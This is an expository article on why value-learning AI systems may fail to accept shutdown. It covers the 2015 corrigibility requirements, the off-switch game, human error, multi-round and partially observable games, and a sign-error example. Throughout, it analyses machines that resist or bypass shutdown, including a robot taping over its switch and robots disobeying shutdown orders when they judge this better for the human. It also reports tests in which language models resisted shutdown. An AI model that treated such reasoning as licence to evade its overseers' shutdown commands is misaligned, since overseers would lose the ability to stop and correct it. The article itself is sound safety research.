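# Why simple shutdown guarantees fail in value-learning AI systems, and what a sound design would need

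## What value learning is and what a shutdown guarantee must promise

Value learning is an approach to building AI systems in which the designers do not write down the goal. Instead, the system starts with a range of possibilities about what people want, updates them based on what people do and say, and chooses its actions by its current estimate. The approach appealed to researchers partly because people are bad at stating their goals exactly. It also seemed to give the system its own incentive to accept correction, including an order to switch off. Since 2015, researchers have disputed how far that incentive extends and whether anyone could rely on it in a faulty system.

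### Estimating what someone wants

A household robot is tidying a study and can either shred a pile of papers on the floor or leave it. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how good it is. Here, shredding is worth 10 to the owner if the papers are junk and −40 if she still needs them, while leaving the pile is worth 0. The robot doesn't know whether she needs them, but its *prior*, the probabilities it holds before seeing any evidence, is 90% junk and 10% needed. The *expected value* of shredding is the average of its two possible values, weighted by their probabilities. This is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5, which is higher than the 0 for leaving the pile, so the robot shreds the papers.

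Suppose the owner first pulls a sheet out of the pile and files it. People rarely file junk, so the probability that she needs the rest goes up. The robot calculates the revised probabilities, called the *posterior*, by multiplying each prior probability by how likely the owner's behaviour would be in that case, then rescaling the results to add up to one. Once the probability of "needed" passes 20%, shredding has a negative expected value and the robot leaves the pile alone. The unknown is usually written as a reward parameter, θ. In the study, θ has two possible values, "junk" and "needed", and a robot that knew θ would know the owner's whole reward function.

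Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in its simple form. First, a robot that adopts the inferred reward function takes on the human's wants as its own, so it learns to want coffee by observing someone who craves it every morning. Second, the method assumes that the person does her task efficiently, as if no robot were there. A person who knows that a robot is learning from her does better to teach it, for instance by explaining the steps or showing it where the spare coffee is.

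Their alternative was a game between a human and a robot, which later writers call an *assistance game*. At the start, θ is drawn at random from the prior. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the prior. In every round, both observe the state of the world, s, take actions a_H and a_R, see each other's action, and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Because they share this reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by making θ easy to learn. In a cooking game from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the human sometimes does best to wait a turn, because picking any ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot about the recipe. If she were cooking alone, waiting would waste the turn.

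Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ. Under these strategies, the owner's past actions, including a command to stop, affect what the robot does in a given state only by changing that posterior.

### Why a fixed goal gives a machine a reason to stay on

Suppose the robot instead has a fixed goal and earns points only for clearing piles, at 10 points each. There are five piles, and the robot estimates a 30% chance that the owner will switch it off before it starts. If it leaves the off switch alone, it can expect 0.7 × 50 = 35 points. If it first tapes over the switch, it loses a little time, worth perhaps one point, and can expect 49. The robot therefore tapes over the switch, even though its program contains no instruction to survive.

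The reason is *instrumental*, because staying on is a means to clearing piles. Stephen Omohundro set out the argument in 2008 and illustrated it in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) with a chess robot, which wins no more games once someone unplugs it. A machine can have this reason to resist shutdown without a programmed instinct for self-preservation, which some people had thought necessary. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that greater intelligence does not remove the problem either. A machine clever enough to work out that its designers meant to give it a different goal still ranks its options by the goal it has.

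Researchers dispute how much follows from this. The philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes the claim that staying on would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that machines with those goals will try to stay on. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) notes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he doesn't rob banks because he cares about other things too. The pile-clearing robot has only one goal, and using its tape takes little effort. A machine that also gave weight to the owner's wishes might leave the switch alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the instrumental argument but concedes that knowing the direction of a pressure without its size is enough to identify an incentive, not to predict what a machine will do. Designers still have to remove or outweigh that incentive.

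### The five requirements of 2015

The problem got its usual formulation from Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI announced their work in October 2014, and they took it to a workshop in Texas the following January. They called a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the default incentives to resist, and they studied a shutdown button as the smallest case of the general problem. Their model has three steps: the machine acts, it observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and it acts again. They listed five requirements for the machine's utility function (for present purposes, its reward function), each of which the household robot can break.

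1. The machine must have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button. *Breach:* the owner presses it and the robot goes on shredding.
2. It must have no incentive to prevent the press. *Breach:* the robot parks with its back to the wall, where the owner cannot reach the button.
3. It must have no incentive to press the button itself or to bring the press about. *Breach:* the robot smashes a lamp so that the alarmed owner will switch it off.
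4. It must have an incentive to build helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too. *Breach:* the robot programs a second machine with no off switch, then shuts down on command while the second machine shreds the papers.
5. Otherwise it must pursue its normal task. *Breach:* the robot never leaves its charging dock, which makes it perfectly safe to switch off and useless.

Soares and colleagues included the third requirement because they feared that a machine that scores higher when switched off than when left on might do deliberate harm to get someone to press the shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, leaves the requirement out of his own version because a machine about to cause a catastrophe should encourage its own shutdown. Both concerns are reasonable. A robot that reports a fault and suggests that its owner switch it off also causes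 the button to be pressed, like the robot that breaks the lamp, and the 2015 wording does not distinguish between the two.

The fourth requirement raises the question of what counts as shutdown. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) treats the machine's decision to obey and the shutdown of the machine and all its subagents as separate variables, so a robot can obey while its subagents keep working. Even for a single machine, the stopping point is unclear. For example, a robot halfway down the stairs with a heavy box should probably put the box down first. The fourth requirement also conflicts with the fifth, because making subagents obedient takes time away from the task. Soares and colleagues saw no easy way to set this trade-off. A machine told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might spend its time checking that it could still shut down.

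All five requirements concern the system's incentives. The aim was a machine with no reason to resist shutdown, rather than one that has a reason but cannot act on it. Soares and his co-authors tried several utility functions and found none that met all five.

### Why value learning looked like a way out

In the earlier example, the robot is unsure whether its owner needs the papers, and she presses the button as it reaches for the pile. Suppose the robot's model of her is that she presses in 95% of cases when she needs the papers, and by mistake in 5% of cases when she doesn't. The probability that she needs them then rises from 10% to about 68% (0.095 ÷ 0.14), and the expected value of shredding falls from 5 to about −24. The robot switches off because switching off is worth 0, which is now the best option by its own estimate of what the owner wants.

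The robot's behavior changes because it treats the press as evidence about θ. If it could learn nothing more about θ, it would act exactly as if shredding had a fixed value of 5, however uncertain it was. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, circulated in 2016 and presented at a conference in 2017) builds its proposal on this observation. Its robot works for the human's benefit but does not assume that it knows what that benefit is, so it can learn something from a press by a person that it could not learn from a lightning strike. In the game, the robot may act at once, wait for the human's verdict, or switch itself off, and the paper proves that an uncertain robot facing a rational human does best to wait.

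This appeared to meet the 2015 requirements without any special code for the button. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, later made the connection explicit by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game, in which the robot can block the shutdown or cause it. As *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes, the result requires the robot to be optimising the human's utility already, and how to build such a robot is an open problem.

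Soares and his co-authors had considered uncertainty about the utility function and rejected it. They imagined a machine that must maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans and find out what satisfies them. Its programmers expect that if it does something alarming, they can simply express their dissatisfaction. The machine investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resists attempts to stop it from drugging people. It can be corrected about which drug to use, but it cannot learn that its designers were wrong to define the goal as inner satisfaction, because that is not among the possibilities it considers.

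### An incentive to obey and a guarantee of obedience

Ryan Carey took up this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017, revised 2018), which he wrote with MIRI's support as a reply to the off-switch game. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name of the assistance game. Carey accepted the theorem but questioned its assumptions, using small games to show that a sign error in the reward function can remove the incentive to obey. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors had left the study of model errors to future work. The exchange is easier to follow if we separate three claims about the household robot.

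A robot may usually obey, perhaps stopping on 990 of the last 1,000 presses of its shutdown button. That record supports a forecast for the next press only to the extent that the next press resembles the earlier ones. Obedience can also depend on how instructions are worded. In tests of language models that Thorstad reviews, an explicit instruction to allow shutdown nearly ended resistance in some models but left it frequent in another.

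Another claim is that the robot has an incentive to obey if its model is right. The calculation that lowered shredding from 5 to −24 is one such argument. It covers presses that nobody has tested, but it depends on the prior, the reward function and the robot's assumptions about how the owner behaves. Short statements of the idea tend to leave out the condition. For example, *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes Stuart Russell's line in *Human Compatible* that machines uncertain about their objectives "will allow themselves to be switched off", which reads as a promise when taken out of context.

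A shutdown guarantee must ensure that the robot obeys even if its model is wrong. Suppose the designers assumed that nobody keeps important papers on the floor and set the prior for "needed" to zero. Zero times anything is zero, so no press can raise it. Reasoning correctly from this false assumption, the robot will treat the press as one of the owner's occasional mistakes, value shredding at 10, and carry on.

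Smaller errors do less damage. With a prior of 2% when the correct prior is 10%, a press still raises the probability of "needed" to about 28%, above the 20% threshold, and the robot stops. With a prior of 1%, the probability reaches only about 16%, and the robot shreds. This lends some support to Thorstad's argument that a machine can be far from perfect and still heed an emphatic request to stop, since the request is itself strong evidence that something bad is about to happen. He concludes that those who expect catastrophic resistance should defend the assumption that machines will be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. That is a fair demand to make of a forecast, but a guarantee must also cover confused machines, however rare they turn out to be.

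It has to do so because the button, as Carey describes it, is meant for cases where every other assurance has failed, for example when the machine is already ignoring its operators. If the robot's estimate of the owner's wishes were reliable, she would seldom need to press the button. The most important presses will therefore tend to come when the model is wrong, which is when an incentive that depends on the model is weakest.

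Every shutdown guarantee depends on some assumptions, since part of the machine has to work for a button to do anything. Carey asks for fewer assumptions, and ones that engineers can check. He would rather rely on one small module, with code simple enough to verify, than on the correctness of an entire prior and reward function.

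## When uncertainty about human preferences makes a machine accept shutdown

The off-switch game is the simplest assistance game about shutdown. A robot has one action in mind, *a*, whose value to the human is U_a. She knows U_a, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass human oversight, for example by disabling its off switch. The payoff is U_a.
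- It can tell the human what it wants to do and wait. She either switches it off, for a payoff of 0, or lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U_a.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.

The human and the robot receive the same payoff, and the game ends there. Waiting leads only to outcomes the robot could have brought about itself, but it lets the human, who knows U_a, choose between them.

### Why an uncertain robot waits

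*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. Rob, a personal assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking is therefore worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0.

Now suppose that Rob proposes the hotel first and that Alice approves exactly when the booking would be good for her. She has a 60% chance of approving, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. If she refuses, the outcome is worth 0. Deferring to her is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, or 8 more than booking outright. The extra 8 points come from avoiding the harmful bookings, which have a 40% chance of occurring and an average value of −20.

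Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this difference Δ, the robot's incentive to let the human switch it off:

Δ = E[π(U_a) × U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}

E is the expected value, and π(U_a) is the probability that the human lets an action worth U_a go ahead. The first term is the value of waiting. The second is the value of the robot's better option if it does not wait, either acting or switching itself off. In the hotel example, Δ is 18 − 10 = 8.

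Their first theorem covers a rational human, who allows the action if U_a is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. With such a human, Δ is never negative, and it is positive if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This is because Δ is the smaller of two quantities, neither of which can be negative: the expected loss she prevents if the robot would otherwise have acted (8 for the hotel) and the expected gain she permits if it would otherwise have switched itself off (18).

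The theorem holds however confident the robot is, but the incentive shrinks as confidence grows. If Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, he is 90% sure Alice would like it. Booking is then worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Δ is only 0.5. With a bell-shaped (normal) belief centred on 10, Δ falls from about 7.6 when the standard deviation is 30 to about 0.04 when it is 5.

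Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on the value of information. Under certain conditions, free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average, because it can only improve the decision. Rob learns from Alice's reply whether U_a is positive or negative, and he should give up at most 8 points to hear it. By contrast, if a faulty booking system blocked 40% of bookings regardless of their value, waiting for it would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 Rob gets by bypassing it.

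A corollary is that, for a robot that is certain of U_a, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational, and even then it only ties with the best alternative. For example, a robot that knows the action is worth 10 gains nothing by asking a human who always chooses correctly, and it loses value on average by asking one who might say no by mistake. The robot therefore has an incentive to defer only if it is both uncertain about what the human wants and confident that she will choose well.

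Increasing a robot's uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but can also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy signal of each customer's preferences. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the signal justified. Uncertainty beyond that level reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, because a robot that is too uncertain about a customer's preferences cannot pick a sensible action to propose.

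### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer at random in a share *e* of cases, and Rob knows this rate. Her right answers are worth 18 on average. When she is wrong, she rejects the good hotels and approves the bad ones, which is worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Deferring is therefore worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, or 18 − 26e. If she errs in 10% of cases, this comes to 15.4, and Rob still asks. If she errs in more than about 31% of cases, deferring is worth less than 10, the value of booking without asking. Rob then has no incentive to defer, even though his beliefs about the hotel and about Alice are correct.

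*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends this calculation to any belief and any pattern of human error. The robot needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the probabilities that the human decides correctly in each case. The robot should wait rather than act if the expected loss the human would prevent by stopping a bad action is larger than the expected gain she would lose by stopping a good one.

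An eager robot stops asking because of mistaken refusals, which in this game means Alice pressing the off switch when she shouldn't. For the original hotel, Rob compares 8 times the share of bad hotels that Alice refuses with 18 times the share of good hotels that she refuses. If she refuses every bad hotel, he will still ask as long as she refuses no more than 44% of the good ones. If she never refuses a good hotel, he loses nothing by asking, however many bad ones she lets through.

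Wängberg and colleagues fit human error into standard game theory by treating the human as a rational player who sometimes wants the exact opposite of what is good for her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this counterintuitive, and it is, as a description of human error. The calculation still holds, because a person with only two possible replies can err only by choosing the worse one.

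Real mistakes are probably not random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, with a parameter β for how error-prone she is. If β is 10, she lets through an action worth −5 about 38% of the time, but one worth −40 only about 2% of the time. For a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derived

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

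Here π′ is the rate at which her probability of approving rises as the action gets better, so its average measures how closely her decisions follow the action's value. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term, |μ| × Pr(C), is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first term is what it gains because her decisions depend on U_a.

Their example of a negative Δ is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler pressing a big red off button would be little evidence of whether the car was driving well. They think it would be irresponsible to give the child the button.

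Benavoli and colleagues rebuilt the game to include the learning that comes before the decision. In a signalling game, an informed player sends a message and an uninformed player acts on it. Here the message is a set of the human's past choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she preferred. The robot infers a distribution over her utility function from those choices, then decides whether to serve a new recipe, keep to the old one or let her decide. Her rationality is *bounded*, meaning that she cannot always tell which of two similar options she likes better. They proved four results:

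| | Robot certain of her utilities | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human with bounded rationality | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal only if its expected value is at least that of acting or doing nothing |

So when humans make mistakes, uncertainty is necessary for deference but not sufficient. The paper also compares four ways for the robot to learn from human choices, using 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly drawn utility function and 30 noisy choices. The method that kept only a single best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. The other three kept a distribution over utility functions and made broadly similar decisions. The simulations illustrate the proof more than they test it. In practice, though, a robot still has plenty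 to learn about someone's tastes after 30 noisy choices, and if its software doesn't represent that uncertainty, it will behave as though it were certain.

### When there is more than one round

The original game ends after one decision, so a robot that shuts down loses only the action it proposed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lists the single round among the assumptions later researchers have relaxed. A game of 100 rounds shows the effect of relaxing this assumption. The game has two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1 each time the robot takes it. In each round, the robot may take an action, propose one, skip the round or shut down for good. The human can answer a proposal with "go ahead" or "shut down", but the robot decides whether to comply.

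In the first round, the robot proposes the action worth −1, and she tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that this action is not worth taking. In a one-round game it would now shut down, but here it has 99 rounds left and another action that might be good. If it sits out the rest of the round and proposes the other action in the next one, she will approve, and it can earn 99 points for her by the end. Shutting down would earn 0, so the robot disobeys.

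Part of the problem is that the human has only two replies, and "shut down" is the only one that rejects a proposal. The robot therefore cannot tell whether she is rejecting that proposal or wants it to stop altogether. Adding a third reply, "wait", fixes this by letting her reject the proposal while keeping the robot on. A rational human who knows that a better action is available will say "wait". If she says "shut down" instead, the robot can infer that nothing else it might propose is worth doing, so it has no reason to stay on.

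This repair works only if she never confuses the two replies. Suppose the robot thinks the untried action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 per round, and she says "shut down" by mistake in 10% of the cases where she should say "wait". After a shutdown order, the untried action still has a 9% chance of being good (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If asking loses no points and she judges the next proposal correctly, staying on to ask is worth about 9 points over the 99 remaining rounds. Any chance that the order was a mistake is enough to make the robot stay on here, whereas Rob tolerated an error rate of up to 31% in the one-round hotel example.

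Such mistakes are also more likely in a long game. To choose correctly between "wait" and "shut down", the human has to judge everything the robot might still do, which is much harder than judging one hotel booking.

The disobedience in this example is mild, because the robot doesn't carry out the action she rejected and asks before trying another. An owner might prefer that to a robot that switches itself off every time she dislikes a suggestion. But the robot still breaches the first of the 2015 requirements, because it stayed on after she ordered a shutdown.

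### When asking has a cost

The original game has no penalty for asking, but in practice the human has to read the proposal and think about it while the robot waits. If asking lowers the payoff by *c* points, asking an infallible Alice about the first hotel is worth 18 − *c*. Rob expects 10 points from acting without asking, so he asks only if *c* is below 8. For the hotel worth between −10 and 90, he asks only if *c* is below half a point. Human error reduces the value of asking further. If Alice errs in 20% of cases, deferring on the first hotel is worth 12.8 before the penalty, so a 3-point penalty is enough to make Rob act without asking.

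Benavoli and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their signalling game. Once messages carry a penalty, a robot that is certain of the human's utilities never defers, even to a rational human, because the penalty breaks the tie. They advise anyone who values the off switch not to penalise the robot for communicating.

That advice is hard to follow for long. A robot that asked before it moved each sheet of paper in a study would be very safe, but it would save its owner little work. The obvious remedy for human error is to ask about small steps that she can judge easily, but smaller steps require more questions. If each question subtracts half a point, 100 questions subtract 50 points.

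A robot can act without asking and still accept shutdown. It might file papers on its own initiative, for example, but halt when its owner presses the button. In the off-switch game, the option to act at once covers both this robot and one that disables its switch. Benavoli and colleagues likewise interpret every decision not to defer as disabling the switch. For routine work that the owner can interrupt, this makes the robot look more dangerous than it is. But if the action is quick and irreversible, the distinction hardly matters, because the owner will find out too late to stop it.

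### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything that bears on the decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did note that the two sides may have different information, but they used the point to explain why even a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly would need an off switch, since it might lack some fact that makes its plan disastrous. With a capable machine, the human is at least as likely to be the one who lacks a relevant fact, because the machine may have more sensors and work faster than the person in charge of it.

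Garber and colleagues therefore let the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. They kept the shared payoff, the rational human, the single round and the free feedback, so any new reason for the machine to avoid the off switch must come from the difference in information.

Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A human wants to delete some files, and her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. Only she knows which. Her AI assistant has obtained some code for the job, which is either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

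| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks for approval, and not running the code is worth 0. The human then learns nothing about the code from a request. On version 1.0, approving is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, approving is worth 2 on average, so she approves. The overall expected payoff is 1.

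The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code yields 1 on average. When the assistant asks, the human knows the code is modern, so she approves on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 2.5. The overall expected payoff is 7/4, higher than for any other pair of strategies. In half of all cases, the assistant gives the human no chance to stop it, even though she is perfectly rational and they have the same payoffs.

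The gain arises because an assistant that asks selectively gives her one piece of information by asking, whereas one that always asks gives her none. If the assistant could tell her the type of code directly, it could always defer, and they would earn 2 by avoiding both bad combinations.

Garber and colleagues proved two general results for the extreme cases. If the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer at no loss, even if neither knows the full state of the world. If the assistant knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to defer. This suggests an easy policy for designers, which is to keep the human well informed and expect more deference in return. The policy can backfire, as a second version of the game demonstrates. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system and two types of code:

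| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, she cannot tell 1.0 from 1.1. Running the code has an average payoff of −0.75 across those two versions and both types of code, so she approves only on version 2.0. The assistant does best to ask every time, and the expected payoff is 1. If she can see the full number, she can approve type B code on 1.1 and refuse it on 1.0, where running it would lose 5 points. The assistant then does best to ask only about type B and run type A without asking. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, so the human is better off, but the assistant now defers to her in only half of all cases.

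Giving the assistant less information can also make it consult the human less often. In another example, the assistant fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. When it can tell whether her code has few, some or many bugs, it asks her if there are few or some and acts alone if there are many. When it can distinguish only "few" from "more than a few", it asks her only if there are few.

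Better communication can also make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues constructed a game in which the assistant observes one of three facts. If it cannot send messages, it always defers. If it can send one of two messages, it defers only in two rare cases and acts alone in the common one. If it can send one of three messages, it can report everything it has seen, and it can always defer again without loss. The rare cases can be made arbitrarily rare, so a slightly better channel can take the assistant from always deferring to almost never deferring.

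These examples assume that the human works out what a request implies. Some people would instead decide only on what they can see for themselves. The same surprises occur with them. Another surprise is that giving such a person better information can lower the payoff she shares with the assistant, which could give the assistant a reason to keep her less informed.

These results are existence proofs, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such payoffs occur in practice. But one counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that a machine defers more to a better-informed operator.

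### Two objections to the value of asking

The original argument treats deferring as a way to learn, and learning as something a rational machine always wants. Neth disputes both steps.

Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected value and are certain that they will update their probabilities correctly. A designer might prefer a machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do. Such a machine sometimes avoids free information, because it weighs heavily the risk that evidence will mislead it. Machines that reason with ranges of probabilities instead of exact figures can also refuse free information. Even a machine that maximises expected value may refuse it if it doubts that it will update correctly. It has reason for doubt, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and real machines have to approximate. According to Neth, any such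 doubt creates some situation in which the machine does better to refuse the information.

One could reply that designers should not build machines of the first two kinds. Neth finds this reasonable but sees a real drawback, since people who are cautious about risk may want equally cautious assistants. The argument about imperfect updating is harder to avoid because it applies to any physical machine. However, it shows only that some such situation exists, and gives little indication of how often one would arise or how much would be at stake.

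The other objection is that even if Rob wants to learn what Alice prefers, he may not succeed. He may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. In the example where the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, let *e* be the chance that her answer misrepresents her preference. Deferring is then worth 40.5 − 41*e*, which falls below the 40 points for booking outright once *e* passes about 1.2%. For any error rate above zero, Rob will stop deferring if he is confident enough.

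Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already found, in their model of an error-prone human, that a confident robot may not defer. Neth adds a distinction between learning from an answer and being bound by it. Suppose that *e* is 2% and Alice refuses the hotel. Rob now thinks it 84% likely that she really dislikes it. If she does, booking loses her only 5 points on average, and if she doesn't, it gains her 45. Booking is still worth about 2.8 points, so Rob would book against her stated wish. Hearing her answer doesn't lower his expected payoff, because he can ignore it. But an off switch is useful to Alice only if he has to obey it, and that would lower his expected payoff from 40 to about 39.7.

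Designers might try to prevent this by building Rob to assume that people never send misleading signals. Neth doubts that this assumption would last. A machine that held it would do badly at any task that involves negotiation, such as the board game Diplomacy, and few people would want to deploy it for important work.

### When a useful assistant should not defer

In every case so far, the robot bypasses the off switch because it correctly calculates that doing so is better for the human, so it is fair to ask why anyone should object. The toddler is safer without the button. A homeowner does not want to approve the removal of every sheet of paper. The user in the File Deletion Game would choose the 7/4 policy herself if someone explained it to her. Neth acknowledges this argument and notes that Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that robots should not always defer to people who are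 behaving irrationally. On this view, complete deference is the wrong goal, and a good assistant asks only when it has real doubts.

Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff in such a game may not capture everything the human cares about. It might depend on whether the files are gone but not on whether she minds that a program ran without her permission. The strategy with the highest payoff may then not be the best one for her, and designers have to decide in each setting how much payoff to give up for more deference.

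Neth's answer is that Rob's reasoning looks sensible from outside if his prior beliefs about Alice are reasonable, but very bad if they are strange. The off-switch game attracted interest because it seemed to free designers from specifying the right reward function, since the robot would defer to people anyway. But once people can send misleading signals, whether the robot defers depends on its prior over their preferences, which is presumably as hard to get right as the reward function.

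Russell imagines a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot may carry out such a plan without asking if it is confident that people would accept it and knows that their answers are sometimes unreliable. Neth argues that even if the robot defers in almost every other case, one exception of this kind could be a catastrophe. He also sees no reason to expect such exceptions to be extremely rare, because misleading signals about preferences are fairly common.

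The defence is convincing for the toddler and the sheets of paper, because any adult can confirm that the car should drive safely to preschool, and a misfiled sheet does little harm. The defence is much weaker when the action is irreversible and a competent adult would have said no. The off-switch calculation does not distinguish these cases, because in both the robot is confident about the action and expects the human to make mistakes. The cases differ in whether the robot's confidence is justified, which it cannot determine by repeating the calculation with the same prior.

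## What happens when the machine's model of human values is wrong

A single programming error can leave a machine confident and wrong. Carey designed a small game to test how such an error affects the machine's incentive to obey. He started from the *supervision POMDP*, a model that Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) to study when a robot should follow orders. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard description of an agent that acts step by step without seeing everything that matters. The supervision POMDP is an assistance game in which the human orders an action at each step and the robot decides whether to carry it out.

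### A game with a sign error

In the original model, the machine knows the form of the human's reward function, R_H(θ, s, a), but not the value of θ. Here s is the state of the world and a is the machine's action. Carey's "supervision POMDP with imperfection" drops the assumption that the machine knows this form. At the start, θ and the machine's own reward function, R_R, are drawn from a joint distribution P₀, and R_R may differ from R_H. The machine treats R_R as correct and picks the action with the highest expected reward under R_R and its posterior over θ.

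Carey also added a shutdown action, a_SD, which ends the game in an off state. The human can order this action, and the machine can perform it, only in certain states called *button states*. To interpret orders, the machine assumes that the human gives the best order with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one at random, where ε is between 0 and 1%.

In the first game, which has no shutdown button, the machine chooses between a safe path, worth 1, and a risky path, worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 90% of cases the machine has the right reward function. In the other 10%, its reward function has a plus sign instead of the minus, so it values the risky path at 2 + 52θ.

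| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky path, true reward | 2 | −50 |
| Risky path, as the faulty machine values it | 2 | 54 |
| Safe path | 1 | 1 |
| Shutdown (in the second game) | 0 | 0 |

A working machine earns the human 1.5 on average here. If θ is 1, she orders the safe path. With ε at 1%, that order raises the machine's probability for θ = 1 from 50% to 99.5%. The machine now values the risky path at about −50, so it obeys. If θ is 0, she orders the risky path and gets 2.

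The faulty machine takes the risky path whatever she orders, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. This does no harm when θ is 0. When θ is 1, she loses 50, and the fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases. Even if she always gives the best possible orders, her average over all cases is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

She would do better to leave the machine in its box. The average is positive only if fewer than about 6% of machines have the fault.

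In the second game, Carey turns the last state before the risky payoff into a button state, where the human can order a shutdown worth 0. The faulty machine compares 0 with 2 or 54 and carries on along the risky path, so the best average is still −1.05. A working machine would obey the shutdown order, but the button makes no difference there either, because the machine would already have obeyed the earlier order to take the safe path.

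### Why no order gets through

The faulty machine is uncertain about θ, gives both values the correct prior, and applies Bayes' rule without error. It goes wrong because neither value of θ would make shutdown the best choice.

The point is general. Suppose that some action b is worth more than shutdown under every value of θ that the machine considers possible:

R_R(θ, s, b) > R_R(θ, s, a_SD) for every such θ

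Evidence can change the weights in an expected value, but b has a higher reward than shutdown in every term, so its average is higher whatever the weights are. Decision theorists say that b *dominates* shutdown. A command, argument or demonstration that changes only the machine's probabilities therefore cannot make shutdown its best choice.

Under the machine's model, the human would never order a shutdown here if she were choosing well, so the machine concludes that the order is one of her random slips. She is just as likely to slip when θ is 0 as when θ is 1, so the order is no evidence about θ. The posterior stays at 50% and the expected value of the risky path stays at 28, however many times she repeats the order. Telling the machine the truth, that θ is 1, would make things worse, because it would then value the risky path at 54.

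Programming the machine to assume that she never slips would not help either. Her order would then have probability zero under both values of θ, and Bayes' rule is undefined for evidence with probability zero.

Repeating an order can, however, correct a prior that is too low but not zero. Suppose a machine has the correct reward function but initially gives θ = 1 a probability of 1 in 100,000. One order to take the safe path raises this to about 0.2%, but the machine still values the risky path at about 1.9 and disobeys. If the human repeats the order before the machine moves, the probability rises to about 28% and the machine obeys.

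Milli and colleagues had already proved a broader version of the point. A robot that estimates θ and acts on its estimate will follow an order only if the order is the best action for at least one θ it allows. This holds even when no single alternative beats the order for every θ. In their example, the reward is a weighted sum of two features, and the three available actions have both features at −1, both at 0, or both at 1. The third action is best if the weights sum to a positive number, the first is best if the sum is negative, and all three tie if it is zero, so the middle action can at best tie.

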